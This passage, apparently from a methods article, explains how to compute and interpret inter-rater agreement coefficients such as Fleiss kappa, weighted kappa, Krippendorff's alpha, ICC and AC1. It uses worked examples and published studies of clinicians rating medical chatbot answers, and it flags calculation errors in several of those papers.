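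For five raters, −0.25 is the lowest value possible. In general the minimum is −1/(n − 1), and a panel reaches it whenever every answer gets the same mix of scores. The reason lies in the way the formula defines chance. When every answer has the same mix, the five scores on one answer are a miniature copy of the whole pool. Drawing twice from the pool is then like drawing one of these five scores, putting it back and drawing again. One time in five, the second draw picks the same rating as the first, which always matches. The other four times, it picks a different clinician's rating, which matches with probability P. For n raters:

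Pₑ = 1/n + [(n − 1)/n] × P

Rearranging this gives P − Pₑ = −(1 − Pₑ)/(n − 1), and dividing by 1 − Pₑ gives the minimum of −1/(n − 1). If the mix of grades varies from one answer to the next, the clinicians must agree more often, so kappa is higher.

The lowest possible Fleiss kappa is −1 for two raters, −0.5 for three and about −0.11 for ten. Many guides, including the radiology overview and the one by Zapf and colleagues, give the range as −1 to 1, which is correct only for two raters. Two raters reach −1 when they disagree on every answer and use the same two scores equally often. Large panels can't disagree completely on a scale with few points, because some members have to give the same score.

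A negative kappa for competent raters often indicates a calculation error. In *Accuracy of LLMs in medical education*, Mishra, Lurie and Mark (2025) compared how ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and a medical teacher answered 40 multiple-choice questions. They reported a Fleiss kappa of −0.056 and concluded that the four disagreed significantly. But they reported that all four gave the same answer to 21 of the 40 questions, so the observed agreement was at least 0.525. The six pairwise Cohen's kappas ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 and imply an expected agreement of only about 0.20.

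Those figures can't produce a negative Fleiss kappa. Working back from the Cohen's kappas gives a value of about 0.63, which would reverse the conclusion. The paper's percentages are also wrong. ChatGPT and the teacher matched on 35 of 40 questions, which is 87.5% rather than 70%. When every rater has judged every item, Fleiss kappa is usually close to the average of the Cohen's kappas for the pairs, so a large gap between them is a good reason to recalculate both.

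### A separate kappa for each dimension

Each dimension needs its own kappa because the same raters can agree on one dimension and not on another, as Philipp and colleagues' physicians did. When Zapf and colleagues had four senior pathologists assess 50 breast cancer biopsies, observed agreement was 96% on the oestrogen receptor group but only 10% on the rate at which the cells were multiplying. Some of that gap probably reflects the number of possible values, since exact matches are rarer on a finer scale, but one combined figure would still have described neither measurement.

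Pooling scores across dimensions can also produce a positive kappa when clinicians agree only by chance. Suppose the clinicians choose between 4 and 5 at random for correctness, and between 1 and 2 at random for relevance. Kappa is about 0 on each dimension. If all the scores go into one table, half of the pairs still match, but the expected agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.25 because each of the four scores now has a share of 0.25. The pooled kappa is (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.33, only because the clinicians gave higher scores for correctness than for relevance.

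Averaging the separate kappas avoids this error but still hides which dimension has low agreement. A panel with a kappa of 0.80 for correctness and 0.20 for relevance has an average of 0.50, which makes its relevance scores look more reliable than they are.

### What the p-value shows

Papers often report a p-value with kappa, usually from a test of whether the true kappa is zero. For instance, *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity* tested whether agreement between radiotherapists was "attributable to chance" or greater than chance. A small p-value is evidence that the raters' scores depend at least partly on what they are rating.

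Agreeing more often than chance would predict is a very low standard for trained clinicians. In the ten-answer example, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.054. Kappa is about eleven times as large, so the p-value is far below 0.001, even though the study is very small and the clinicians were unanimous on only three answers.

With enough answers, even agreement barely above chance can be statistically significant. If five clinicians rated 300 answers and used the five scores in the same proportions as in the example, a kappa of 0.02 would give a p-value below 0.05. The clinicians would match on about 26.5% of pairs, compared with 25.0% by chance. A paper could truthfully report that this agreement was significantly better than chance, even though the panel's scores would be too inconsistent to rely on.

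The p-value also can't show that kappa is above some useful level, such as 0.40. That requires a confidence interval, and Gwet warns against building one from the standard error used in this test. Fleiss and two colleagues derived that standard error in 1979 on the assumption that the raters agree only by chance, so it is suitable for testing that assumption but not for measuring the precision of a kappa of 0.60.

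## Skewed scores, ordered scores and other agreement coefficients

Fleiss kappa has two limitations that matter for five-point scores. It ignores the order of the scores, so it treats scores of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. It can also fall to zero or below when clinicians give almost every answer the same score, even though they rarely disagree. Other coefficients address one problem or the other, and the choice of coefficient can change a published result from "no agreement" to "almost perfect" for the same ratings.

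### Giving credit for near misses

In the ten-answer example, the clinicians disagreed on 30 of the 100 pairs of ratings, and they were never more than one point apart. Fleiss kappa was 0.60. Weighted kappa takes the size of each disagreement into account:

κ(weighted) = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same answer. Dₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings in the study. If every disagreement counts as 1, whatever its size, the formula gives Fleiss kappa. With linear weights, a disagreement counts as the number of points between the two scores. With quadratic weights, it counts as the square of that number, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference.

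For the ten answers, Dₒ is 0.30 with either set of weights, because 30% of the pairs differ by one point and one squared is one. Two random ratings would differ by 1.45 points on average, so the linear-weighted kappa is 1 − 0.30/1.45 = 0.79. The average squared difference between two random ratings would be 3.49, so the quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.91.

Suppose a clerical error then changes every 4 to a 1, every 3 to a 4 and every 1 to a 3. Answer A3, which had four 5s and a 4, now has four 5s and a 1. Fleiss kappa stays at 0.60, because the same pairs of ratings still match and the error only swaps the shares of ratings between categories. The linear-weighted kappa drops to 0.55 and the quadratic-weighted kappa to 0.49.

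Weighting also matters when two clinicians give answer A10 a 5 instead of a 2. This change barely affects Fleiss kappa but lowers the quadratic-weighted kappa from 0.91 to 0.65.

If a paper reports a "weighted kappa" without naming the weights, readers can't tell whether the other version would have given 0.79 or 0.91. Both versions also treat the steps between scores as equally important, which may not be true. On the illustrative correctness scale described earlier, the error that separates a 3 from a 4 would change what the patient does, but the error that separates a 4 from a 5 wouldn't. A team could set its own weights to reflect this, but then nobody could compare its kappa with anyone else's.

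### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same formula, 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, and the team again chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. Like Fleiss kappa, it estimates chance agreement from the pooled ratings. It differs from Fleiss kappa mainly by allowing missing ratings and by never pairing a rating with itself when calculating Dₑ. The second difference matters only in small studies. For the ten answers, alpha is 0.61 if all disagreements count equally and 0.92 with squared distances.

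Researchers therefore have to publish the distance with the result. Philipp and colleagues counted all disagreements equally for correctness, where the only verdicts were "correct" and "incorrect". For difficulty they used squared distances, so "easy" against "hard" counted four times as much as "easy" against "medium". The physicians agreed poorly on difficulty even though the coefficient gave near misses less weight.

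The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats the scores as ordinary numbers and splits their variation into parts:

ICC = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation between ratings of the same answer)

The ICC has no separate term for chance, but it would still be close to zero if the scores had nothing to do with the answers, because the answers' average scores would then differ only through noise. For the ten answers, the simplest version of the ICC is 0.92, almost the same as the quadratic-weighted kappa. Fleiss and Jacob Cohen showed in 1973 that the two are closely related, so reporting both does not give two independent pieces of evidence.

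When every rater rates every answer, the team must also decide whether differences in strictness count as disagreement. If one clinician always scores one point below another, an ICC for "consistency" is 1, because they rank the answers identically, but an ICC for "absolute agreement" is lower. Absolute agreement is the better choice when the published result is a mean score, since a stricter panel would have produced a lower mean.

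*Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* (Karaca, Başer and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these coefficients. Two oral surgeons rated 120 answers from four chatbots about complications of wisdom-tooth removal. For overall quality, rated on a five-point scale, the absolute-agreement ICC was between 0.904 and 0.930 for each chatbot. These figures are for the average of the two surgeons' scores, which is more reliable than one surgeon's score. The surgeons also counted how many of three essential steps each answer covered. They gave the same count to 94.2% of answers, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.826.

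An ICC depends heavily on how much the answers differ. If the team in the ten-answer example had collected only answers A1 to A5, which all got fours and fives, the ICC would have been 0.41 instead of 0.92, even though the clinicians' exact agreement would have been slightly higher, at 76% instead of 70%.

### Merging scores

A team can also merge neighbouring scores, which removes some near misses instead of weighting them. In the example, merging 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 leaves three categories and removes 22 of the 30 disagreements. Observed agreement rises from 0.70 to 0.92. Expected agreement also rises, from 0.25 to 0.42, but Fleiss kappa still rises from 0.60 to 0.86.

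An early test of ChatGPT had a similar result. In 2023, physicians from 17 specialties graded the chatbot's answers to their own questions on a six-point accuracy scale. Two of them graded the same 44 answers about melanoma and cancer immunotherapy, with a kappa of 0.3. Merging the six points into three pairs raised it to 0.5. For 60 answers about common conditions, the same change raised kappa from 0.4 to 0.5. These figures are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the last one runs from 0.03 to 0.9). The model is long out of date, but the physicians' difficulty in telling neighbouring points apart is not specific to it.

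Merging can also lower kappa, depending on where the team splits the scale. The table shows all four ways to split the scores for the same ten answers into two groups.

| Split | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Fleiss kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2–5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 1–2 against 3–5 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 1–3 against 4–5 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1–4 against 5 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

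A team that tried all four and published the best would report 0.92 for clinicians whose kappa on the original scale was 0.60. The team should choose the split before anyone sees the scores and base it on the purpose of the study, such as deciding whether an answer is good enough to send to a patient. The published result should use the merged categories too, because a kappa for three categories doesn't describe the reliability of a mean calculated from five.

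In the top row of the table, the clinicians agreed on 90% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.32. Just four of the 50 ratings were 1s, so two ratings picked at random would have fallen in the same group 85% of the time.

### The prevalence effect

This fall in kappa when nearly all the ratings are in one category is called the prevalence effect. It is a particular risk in studies of good language models.

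Suppose five clinicians rate ten excellent answers. Eight answers get a 5 from all five clinicians, and the other two get four 5s and one 4 each. The clinicians match on 92 of the 100 pairs of ratings, so the observed agreement P is 0.92. But 48 of the 50 ratings are 5s, so the expected agreement is 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.9232. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

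The result is so unstable because kappa's denominator, the gap between perfect agreement and chance agreement, is only about eight percentage points. A tiny difference in the number of matches therefore makes a large difference in kappa. If both 4s had gone to the same answer, kappa would have been 0.22.

Weighting doesn't change kappa here because the clinicians used only two neighbouring scores, so every disagreement is the same size. The weighted kappas are also −0.04, and Krippendorff's alpha and the ICC are both −0.02.

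*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* isolates the effect using real data on 60 animal eyes. Two examiners decided whether each animal could be used for breeding, and they agreed on 53 eyes (88%). Both said yes for 52 of these and no for one, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers split the 53 agreements into 27 joint yeses and 26 joint noes, without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

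The same effect occurs when most answers are bad. In the German flashcard study, the gap between raw agreement and kappa was widest for the two weakest models, whose answers the physicians accepted only 13.6% and 16.6% of the time.

### Other assumptions about chance

Some coefficients avoid the prevalence effect by estimating chance agreement differently. They keep the basic formula for kappa and change only Pₑ.

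Randolph's kappa treats every category as equally likely by chance, so Pₑ is 1/k on a k-point scale, or 0.20 on a five-point scale, whatever scores the clinicians gave. The argument for this is that nobody tells clinicians how many fives to award, so the share of each score shouldn't be treated as fixed in advance. For the ten excellent answers, Randolph's kappa is (0.92 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.90.

A weakness of Randolph's kappa is that unused points on the scale raise it. If the form had offered only 4 and 5, the same ratings would have given a value of 0.84.

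Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) applies the same assumption to two categories. "Bias" here means that one rater says yes more often than another. With two categories, Pₑ is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to 2P − 1. PABAK is therefore raw agreement on a different scale and adds no information to the percentage. In the flashcard study, 84.1% agreement gives a PABAK of 0.682, compared with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.612 and an alpha of 0.598 for the same ratings.

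Kilem Gwet, a statistician, proposed AC1 in 2008. He reasoned that raters guess only when an answer is hard to classify, and that widely spread ratings are a sign of such difficulty. His formula for chance agreement is:

Pₑ = [1 / (k − 1)] × Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

As before, pⱼ is the share of all ratings that fell on score j. Gwet's estimate is highest when all the scores are equally common, where it equals Randolph's 1/k. It shrinks towards zero as the ratings concentrate on one score, while the Fleiss estimate grows towards one. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that Gwet's estimate cannot exceed 0.5. For the ten excellent answers it is (0.96 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 4 = 0.019, which gives an AC1 of 0.92. Gwet also developed a weighted version for ordered scores, AC2.

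The table compares the coefficients for the ten answers of mixed quality and the ten excellent ones.

| Coefficient | Mixed answers | Excellent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Fleiss kappa | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Linear-weighted kappa | 0.79 | −0.04 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.91 | −0.04 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| ICC, one rater | 0.92 | −0.02 |
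| Randolph's kappa | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| AC1 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

Fleiss kappa, Randolph's kappa and AC1 give nearly the same value when the scores are well spread, and the main choice is whether to give near misses partial credit. If the scores are bunched in a few categories, this weighting makes no difference, and the value of a coefficient depends on how it estimates chance agreement.

An AC1 of 0.60 also isn't equivalent to a kappa of 0.60. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate", don't apply to AC1. Researchers don't always follow this advice. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, for example, calls values of 0.80 or above "excellent" for both Cohen's kappa and AC1.

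### Is the low kappa wrong?

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described high agreement with a low kappa as a paradox, and the term is still used. They objected that a coefficient meant to measure agreement could be near zero when two raters almost always agreed. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case where all the raters' agreements fall in one category. In that case, kappa is negative, while AC1 stays close to the observed agreement.

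Gwet argued that kappa overestimates chance agreement. Moons and Vandervieren explain that he objected to estimating it from all the ratings, since most ratings aren't guesses. If clinicians give 48 fives because nearly every answer is excellent, it seems unreasonable to conclude that they would have agreed 92% of the time by luck alone. On this view, the panel that graded the ten excellent answers is reliable and kappa is flawed.

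Many researchers have accepted the argument. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, used AC1 instead of Cohen's kappa to check its physicians' ratings because the scores were skewed. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Google's Med-PaLM 2, reported Randolph's kappa because some faults, such as misunderstanding the question, were rare. Three physicians each rated 140 answers on 12 rating questions, and Randolph's kappa was above 0.8 for ten of these questions and above 0.6 for the other two.

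Defenders of kappa reply that a value near zero is right for a sample like this, because the clinicians haven't shown that they can tell good answers from bad ones. In the example, the two 4s went to different answers, so no two clinicians agreed on a 4. As with the sentence ratings in CQA-Eval, random scoring could have produced the same high figures. If the five clinicians had each given a 5 to a random 96% of the answers without reading them, Randolph's kappa would still have been about 0.90 and AC1 about 0.92.

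The defenders have the better argument about what such a study can conclude, but the critics are right that a low kappa is not evidence of careless rating, since a careful panel and a careless one would produce the same figure. Planted errors, which can also expose lenient raters, would distinguish the two panels. If the team added two answers with serious errors and all five clinicians gave both a 1, Fleiss kappa would rise from −0.04 to 0.80. If the clinicians were clicking without reading, it would stay near zero.

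When the sample can't be changed, separate agreement figures for each category are more informative than any single coefficient, and Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting them. For two raters and a yes-or-no question, agreement on "no" is twice the number of cases both raters marked "no", divided by the total number of "no" ratings they gave. In the original eye data, agreement on "yes" was 94% and agreement on "no" only 22%. The examiners were consistent about which animals could breed but not about which to exclude, and a PABAK of 0.77 would not have shown this.

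The choice of coefficient can reverse a comparison between panels. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), physicians and health equity specialists looked for bias in Med-PaLM 2's answers. Three raters from each group assessed every answer in a set of 240. The table shows the agreement within each group on which of two answers was more biased, with "tie" as a third option.

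| Raters | Randolph's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.658 | 0.008 |
| Health equity specialists | 0.596 | 0.248 |

The physicians look at least as reliable as the specialists when agreement is measured with Randolph's kappa. But the physicians agreed no more than chance would predict when it is measured with alpha, while the specialists agreed somewhat about which answers were worse.

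The physicians also rated single answers. Their Randolph's kappa was 0.983 and their alpha was −0.004 on whether an answer was inaccurate for some groups of people. Those values fit about three flags in 720 ratings, with no two physicians flagging the same answer. The physicians would then have agreed that nearly all the answers were free of this problem, which explains the high kappa, but not on which answers had it, which explains the alpha near zero.

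Physicians can also be wrong when nearly all of them agree that an answer is fine. On a separate set of questions, Med-PaLM 2 repeated a misconception about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, and only one of five physicians flagged it. A high AC1 or Randolph's kappa is therefore weak evidence that answers are free of rare and dangerous faults.

### Published cases

The wisdom-tooth study by Karaca and colleagues includes the most extreme form of the prevalence effect. Both surgeons judged that all 120 answers identified the complication, which left kappa undefined. Karaca and colleagues rightly do not treat this as proof of perfect reliability, particularly since some of the questions named the complication.

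Their result for harmful advice is almost as fragile. Both surgeons flagged the same single answer, so kappa was 1.000. In that answer, Microsoft Copilot advised stopping warfarin, a blood thinner, immediately, then made this conditional on consulting the prescribing doctor. If one surgeon had not flagged it, the two would still have agreed on 119 of 120 answers, but kappa would have been 0. Karaca and colleagues advise caution about the perfect score for this reason.

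Researchers sometimes attribute a low kappa to the prevalence effect when the raters really do disagree. *Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) describes a system that questions patients to reach a diagnosis, which the researchers tested on simulated patients. Three physicians read 41 dialogues, each with two possible final replies from the patient, and chose the more realistic reply or called it a tie. Fleiss kappa was −0.06, which Won and colleagues attribute to skewed preferences that masked "substantial raw agreement".

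Their figures don't support that explanation. The three pairs of physicians agreed on 29%, 34% and 42% of the dialogues, an average of 35%. Combined with the kappa, this implies that about 39% agreement was expected by chance, so a reliable panel could have agreed much more often. AC1, which is less affected by prevalence, was only 0.06. At least two of the three physicians made the same choice in about 70% of the dialogues, but three people choosing at random among three options would do so 78% of the time.

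Won and colleagues also offer a better explanation. One physician, a specialist in digestive diseases, called 22 of the 41 dialogues a tie, mostly those outside that specialty. On the other 19, AC1 rose to 0.48 and average agreement to 58%. Skew does matter there, because the physicians mostly preferred the same simulator, and the published percentages imply a Fleiss kappa of roughly −0.1. But the researchers picked those 19 dialogues using one rater's answers, which removes that rater's ties and so tends to raise agreement by itself. The subset suggests that specialty mattered, but it doesn't change the result for all 41.

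The same paper reports an AC1 of 0.98 for three annotators who checked 265 of the simulated patient's replies against the patient's record. Only 0.75% of the replies contradicted it. If each annotator had flagged a random 0.75% of replies, AC1 would also have been about 0.98.

Differences in how strictly raters score may also contribute to a negative coefficient, alongside bunched scores. *MedTutor* (2026) tested a system that writes teaching material from medical cases. Three radiologists' ratings of one kind of material were within one point of each other 94% of the time and matched exactly 50% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.228. The scores must have bunched in a narrow range for alpha to be so low. But they also had a correlation of 0.325, which suggests that the radiologists ranked the material somewhat alike. A difference in strictness would explain both figures, because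 it lowers alpha but doesn't affect correlation. The remedy would then be a calibration session, since a different coefficient would only hide the problem.

A negative kappa can also result from a mistake. In *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?*, Falis, Gema and colleagues (2024) had four clinicians score ten real and ten generated hospital summaries from 1 to 5. They warn that Fleiss kappa doesn't fully capture ordered scores, so they also report means. For one measure of correctness, the real summaries had a mean of 4.175 and a kappa of −0.386. If all four clinicians scored every summary, the lowest possible Fleiss kappa is −0.33, so neither skew nor near misses can explain that figure. The calculation needs checking before anyone interprets the disagreement.

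### Matching the coefficient to the data

A team should choose its coefficient before it sees the scores, so that it can't pick whichever looks best. It should also publish the observed agreement and the number of ratings at each score. If every answer has the same number of ratings, a reader can use these figures to calculate Fleiss kappa, Randolph's kappa and AC1 without the individual ratings.

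| Data | Suitable coefficient | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories, same number of ratings for every answer | Fleiss kappa | Observed agreement |
| Unordered categories, some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha, all disagreements equal | Number of missing ratings |
| Five-point scores, where near misses matter less | Weighted kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha with distances | The weights or distances, and unweighted kappa |
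| Five-point scores that the team will average | ICC for absolute agreement | Whether it describes one rater or the panel's average |
| Scores merged into fewer categories | Fleiss kappa on the merged categories | The reason for the split, and kappa on the original scale |
| Nearly all ratings in one category | Fleiss kappa, with AC1 or Randolph's kappa beside it | Agreement on the rare category |
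| All ratings in one category | None | The count, and a plan to test harder or deliberately flawed answers |

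## What a kappa of 0.60 tells the reader

Many papers report one kappa and describe it with a single word, such as "moderate". A Fleiss kappa of 0.60 means that the raters achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance, not that they agreed 60% of the time. In the ten-answer example, kappa was 0.60 and raw agreement was 70%.

Raw agreement is always higher than kappa unless agreement is perfect, and the gap depends on how much agreement chance would produce. If clinicians use all five points of a scale equally often, a Fleiss kappa of 0.60 corresponds to 68% agreement. For a yes-or-no question, it corresponds to 80% if the verdicts are evenly split and 93% if nine in ten are "yes".

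Kappa measures how much the clinicians agree, so a kappa of 0.60 doesn't mean 60% of the answers were correct. Suppose someone reversed every score in the ten-answer example, so that each 5 became a 1 and each 4 became a 2. The mean would fall from 3.66 to 2.34, but kappa would still be 0.60 because the same clinicians would still match on the same answers.

### Where "moderate" comes from

The label usually comes from a scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Landis and Koch wanted to name ranges of kappa consistently while discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 48% of 69 patients from New Orleans. The corresponding Cohen's kappas are about 0.21 and 0.30, both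 "fair" on the scale.

Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for the example in their paper. They gave no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 is good enough for any particular purpose. Researchers have since applied the scale in many kinds of studies, including evaluations of chatbots.

Other researchers set different cutoffs. Fleiss used only three bands in a 1981 textbook. Mary McHugh, a nursing researcher, published a stricter scale in 2012 because she thought the usual labels were too lenient for health research. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha for analysing the content of texts, set minimum values for drawing conclusions from the data.

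| Scale | Verdict on 0.60 | Range for that verdict | Next verdict up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Moderate | 0.41 to 0.60 | Substantial |
| Fleiss | Fair to good | 0.40 to 0.75 | Excellent |
| McHugh | Moderate | 0.60 to 0.79 | Strong |
| Krippendorff, for alpha | Too low even for tentative conclusions | Below 0.667 | Tentative conclusions only |

A kappa of 0.60 is at the top of Landis and Koch's "moderate" band and at the bottom of McHugh's. A kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but still "moderate" on McHugh's, so a paper that uses either word should name the scale.

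Because 0.60 lies on a boundary, tiny changes can alter the label. The exact kappa for the ten answers is 0.5998, which is "weak" on McHugh's scale if left unrounded. If the one clinician who gave answer A3 a 4 had given it a 5, kappa would have been 0.65, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, but nobody would think differently about the panel because of that one score.

### The confidence interval

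The ten answers are a small sample of those the model could have given, so kappa would have been different with another ten. One way to estimate by how much is to leave out one answer at a time, a method called the jackknife:

1. Remove A1 and calculate kappa from the other nine answers, which gives 0.57.
2. Put A1 back, remove A2, and continue until each answer has been out once. The ten kappas run from 0.54 (without A7) to 0.62 (without A10).
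3. Subtract the mean of the ten kappas from each one, square the differences and add them up. The total is 0.0071.
4. Multiply by 9/10, which is (N − 1)/N for N answers, and take the square root. The result is the standard error, 0.08.

A rough 95% confidence interval is 0.60 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.44 to 0.76. The data are therefore compatible with "moderate" or "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, and with "weak" agreement on McHugh's. The interval is only approximate because there are so few answers. Replacing 1.96 with 2.26 gives a more cautious interval of 0.42 to 0.78.

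The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. With 100 answers of the same kind, it would be about 0.025 and the interval would run from 0.55 to 0.65, so we still couldn't tell which side of the cutoff a kappa of 0.60 belongs on.

*Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a chapter in Kilem Gwet's handbook on rater agreement, argues that the label given to a kappa value should depend on its standard error as well as its size. A coefficient of 0.50 is "moderate" on the usual scales, but in a study with two raters, ten subjects and two categories it isn't significantly different from zero. In Gwet's simulations, agreement between random ratings was sometimes labelled "excellent", because small samples can produce high values by chance.

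Gwet's remedy is to start at the top of the scale and work down, adding up the probability that the true coefficient is in each band. The label is the first band at which the total passes 95%. For the ten answers, the probability is about 1% for "almost perfect", 50% for "substantial" or better, and 99% for "moderate" or better, so the label is "moderate". With the same standard error, a kappa of 0.65 would still be "moderate", and "substantial" would require at least 0.73. The rule is sensible because it stops a small study from getting a better label through luck, but it keeps the arbitrary cut-offs.

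A large study can have a much narrower interval. *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines* (Zhao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on questions about Chinese medicine. Five experts used a five-point scale to score the accuracy of 1,760 answers, which covered 110 of the questions in English and Chinese. Fleiss kappa was 0.698, with a 95% interval of 0.690 to 0.706.

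That interval is probably too narrow. Each question produced 16 answers, and one confusing question could have caused disagreement about all 16. The interval is also about as wide as one calculated from the standard error for testing a kappa of zero. For the ten answers, that standard error is too small (0.054 instead of 0.08). A better interval would be wider, but almost certainly still above 0.60.

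In the same study, two researchers recorded whether answers included a safety disclaimer. The paper calls their Cohen's kappa of 0.801 "almost perfect", but this falls between the bands it lists, since "substantial" ends at 0.80 and "almost perfect" starts at 0.81. The interval, 0.775 to 0.852, covers parts of both bands, so the data don't justify choosing either label.

These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of answers but not from the choice of clinicians. Philipp and colleagues state that theirs apply only to the physicians who took part. A different panel might have had a kappa well outside the interval.

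### A published case close to 0.60

The German flashcard study by Philipp and colleagues (the MedQADE dataset) shows that the line between "moderate" and "substantial" means little. Its ten physicians gave the 1,000 answers in the shared core of 200 questions up to 10,000 labels, far more than most panels produce.

The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa for all 45 pairs of physicians, separately for each model's answers, and averaged the results. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the ten physicians together.

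| Measure | Average over the five models | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 84.1% | None |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.612 | Substantial |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.598 | Moderate |

Both coefficients describe the same physician labels, and the gap of 0.014 is about what one would expect because they estimate chance agreement differently. Philipp and colleagues reasonably describe the agreement as "moderate to substantial", but by Krippendorff's standard, the alpha is too low for even a tentative conclusion based on individual labels.

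Kappa also varied by model, from 0.555 to 0.656. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers recalculated the coefficients on 1,000 random samples of 200 questions, drawn from the core with repeats allowed. The interval was 0.595 to 0.713 for the highest kappa and 0.526 to 0.646 for a kappa of 0.587. Both intervals include 0.60, so the label remains uncertain even with 200 questions and ten physicians. The researchers did not calculate an interval for the overall average.

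The other 3,600 questions show what this level of agreement means in practice. After two physicians had rated each answer, 2,770 of 18,000 answers (15.4%) had no majority label, in some cases because a physician had abstained. The tenth physician's vote settled 2,537 of these, but it also created ties on 120 answers that had seemed settled. Only one of the first two physicians can have given a verdict on those 120, and the tenth disagreed with it. The final labels alone do not show how many of them depended on one person.

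### Comparing kappas between studies

The experts in Chinese medicine had a kappa of 0.698 and the German physicians had 0.612, but the two values can't be fairly compared as measures of consistency. The experts scored answers against a guideline on a five-point scale, while the physicians judged very short answers as correct or incorrect. The two studies also used different coefficients.

The number of categories and the mix of answers can change kappa even when the clinicians are equally skilled. Suppose each clinician gives the right rating 85% of the time, makes mistakes independently of the others, and is equally likely to choose any of the wrong categories. The table shows the results for four tasks.

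| Task | Raw agreement | Fleiss kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, when 90% of answers deserve a yes | 75% | 0.26 | Fair |
| Yes or no, when half deserve a yes | 75% | 0.49 | Moderate |
| Three categories, equally common | 73% | 0.60 | Moderate |
| Five categories, equally common | 73% | 0.66 | Substantial |

The same clinicians get three different labels, and the highest kappa comes with slightly lower raw agreement. To reach a kappa of 0.60, clinicians would need to be right only 82% of the time on a five-point scale, compared with 89% on an evenly split yes-or-no question. These figures hold only if clinicians make mistakes independently, which they don't if they share a mistaken belief.

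In the German study, the mix of accepted and rejected answers affected kappa. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of the weakest model's answers, most of which they rejected, and kappa was 0.618. They agreed on only 82.9% of another model's answers to the same questions, but kappa was higher, at 0.656.

Kappa also depends on whom the researchers compare. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority verdict of the other nine, rather than with one colleague at a time, average kappa rose from 0.612 to 0.709 and raw agreement from 84.1% to 88.3%. A majority verdict leaves out most of the individual physicians' odd judgments, so a paper that reports "agreement with consensus" will usually have a higher kappa than one that compares pairs of raters, even if its raters are no better.

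Kappas are most comparable when the answers, the scale and the coefficient are the same, for example when two panels score one set of answers. Otherwise, a difference of 0.10 could easily come from differences in study design.

### Warning signs in published figures

Some reported kappas are impossible. Tabrisi, Zdolsek and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction*, asked three chatbots 40 questions about an operation that rebuilds the breast with tissue from the abdomen. Eight plastic surgeons scored the answers and also chose between them. The paper reports these values as Cohen's kappa:

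| Judgement | Reported kappa |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, from 1 to 5 | 0.963 |
| Readability, from 1 to 5 | 0.200 |
| Which answer is least helpful or potentially problematic | −6.125 |
| Which answer to put in a patient brochure | −22.342 |
| Which answer is most correct and easy to understand | −73.428 |

Cohen's kappa can't be lower than −1, so the last three values must be errors. Tabrisi and colleagues interpret them as real disagreement and attribute it to subjective questions. The 0.963 is a more serious problem because it looks plausible and appears in the abstract as evidence of strong agreement on accuracy. If the same procedure produced −73 for another question, nobody should rely on the 0.963 until someone recalculates it.

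The paper gives enough detail to roughly correct one value. It reports the average share of surgeons who chose each chatbot's answer as the most correct and easy to understand, and how much that share varied between questions. If each of the eight surgeons chose one answer per question, these figures imply a Fleiss kappa of about 0.2. This is slightly more agreement than chance would predict, a poor but ordinary result.

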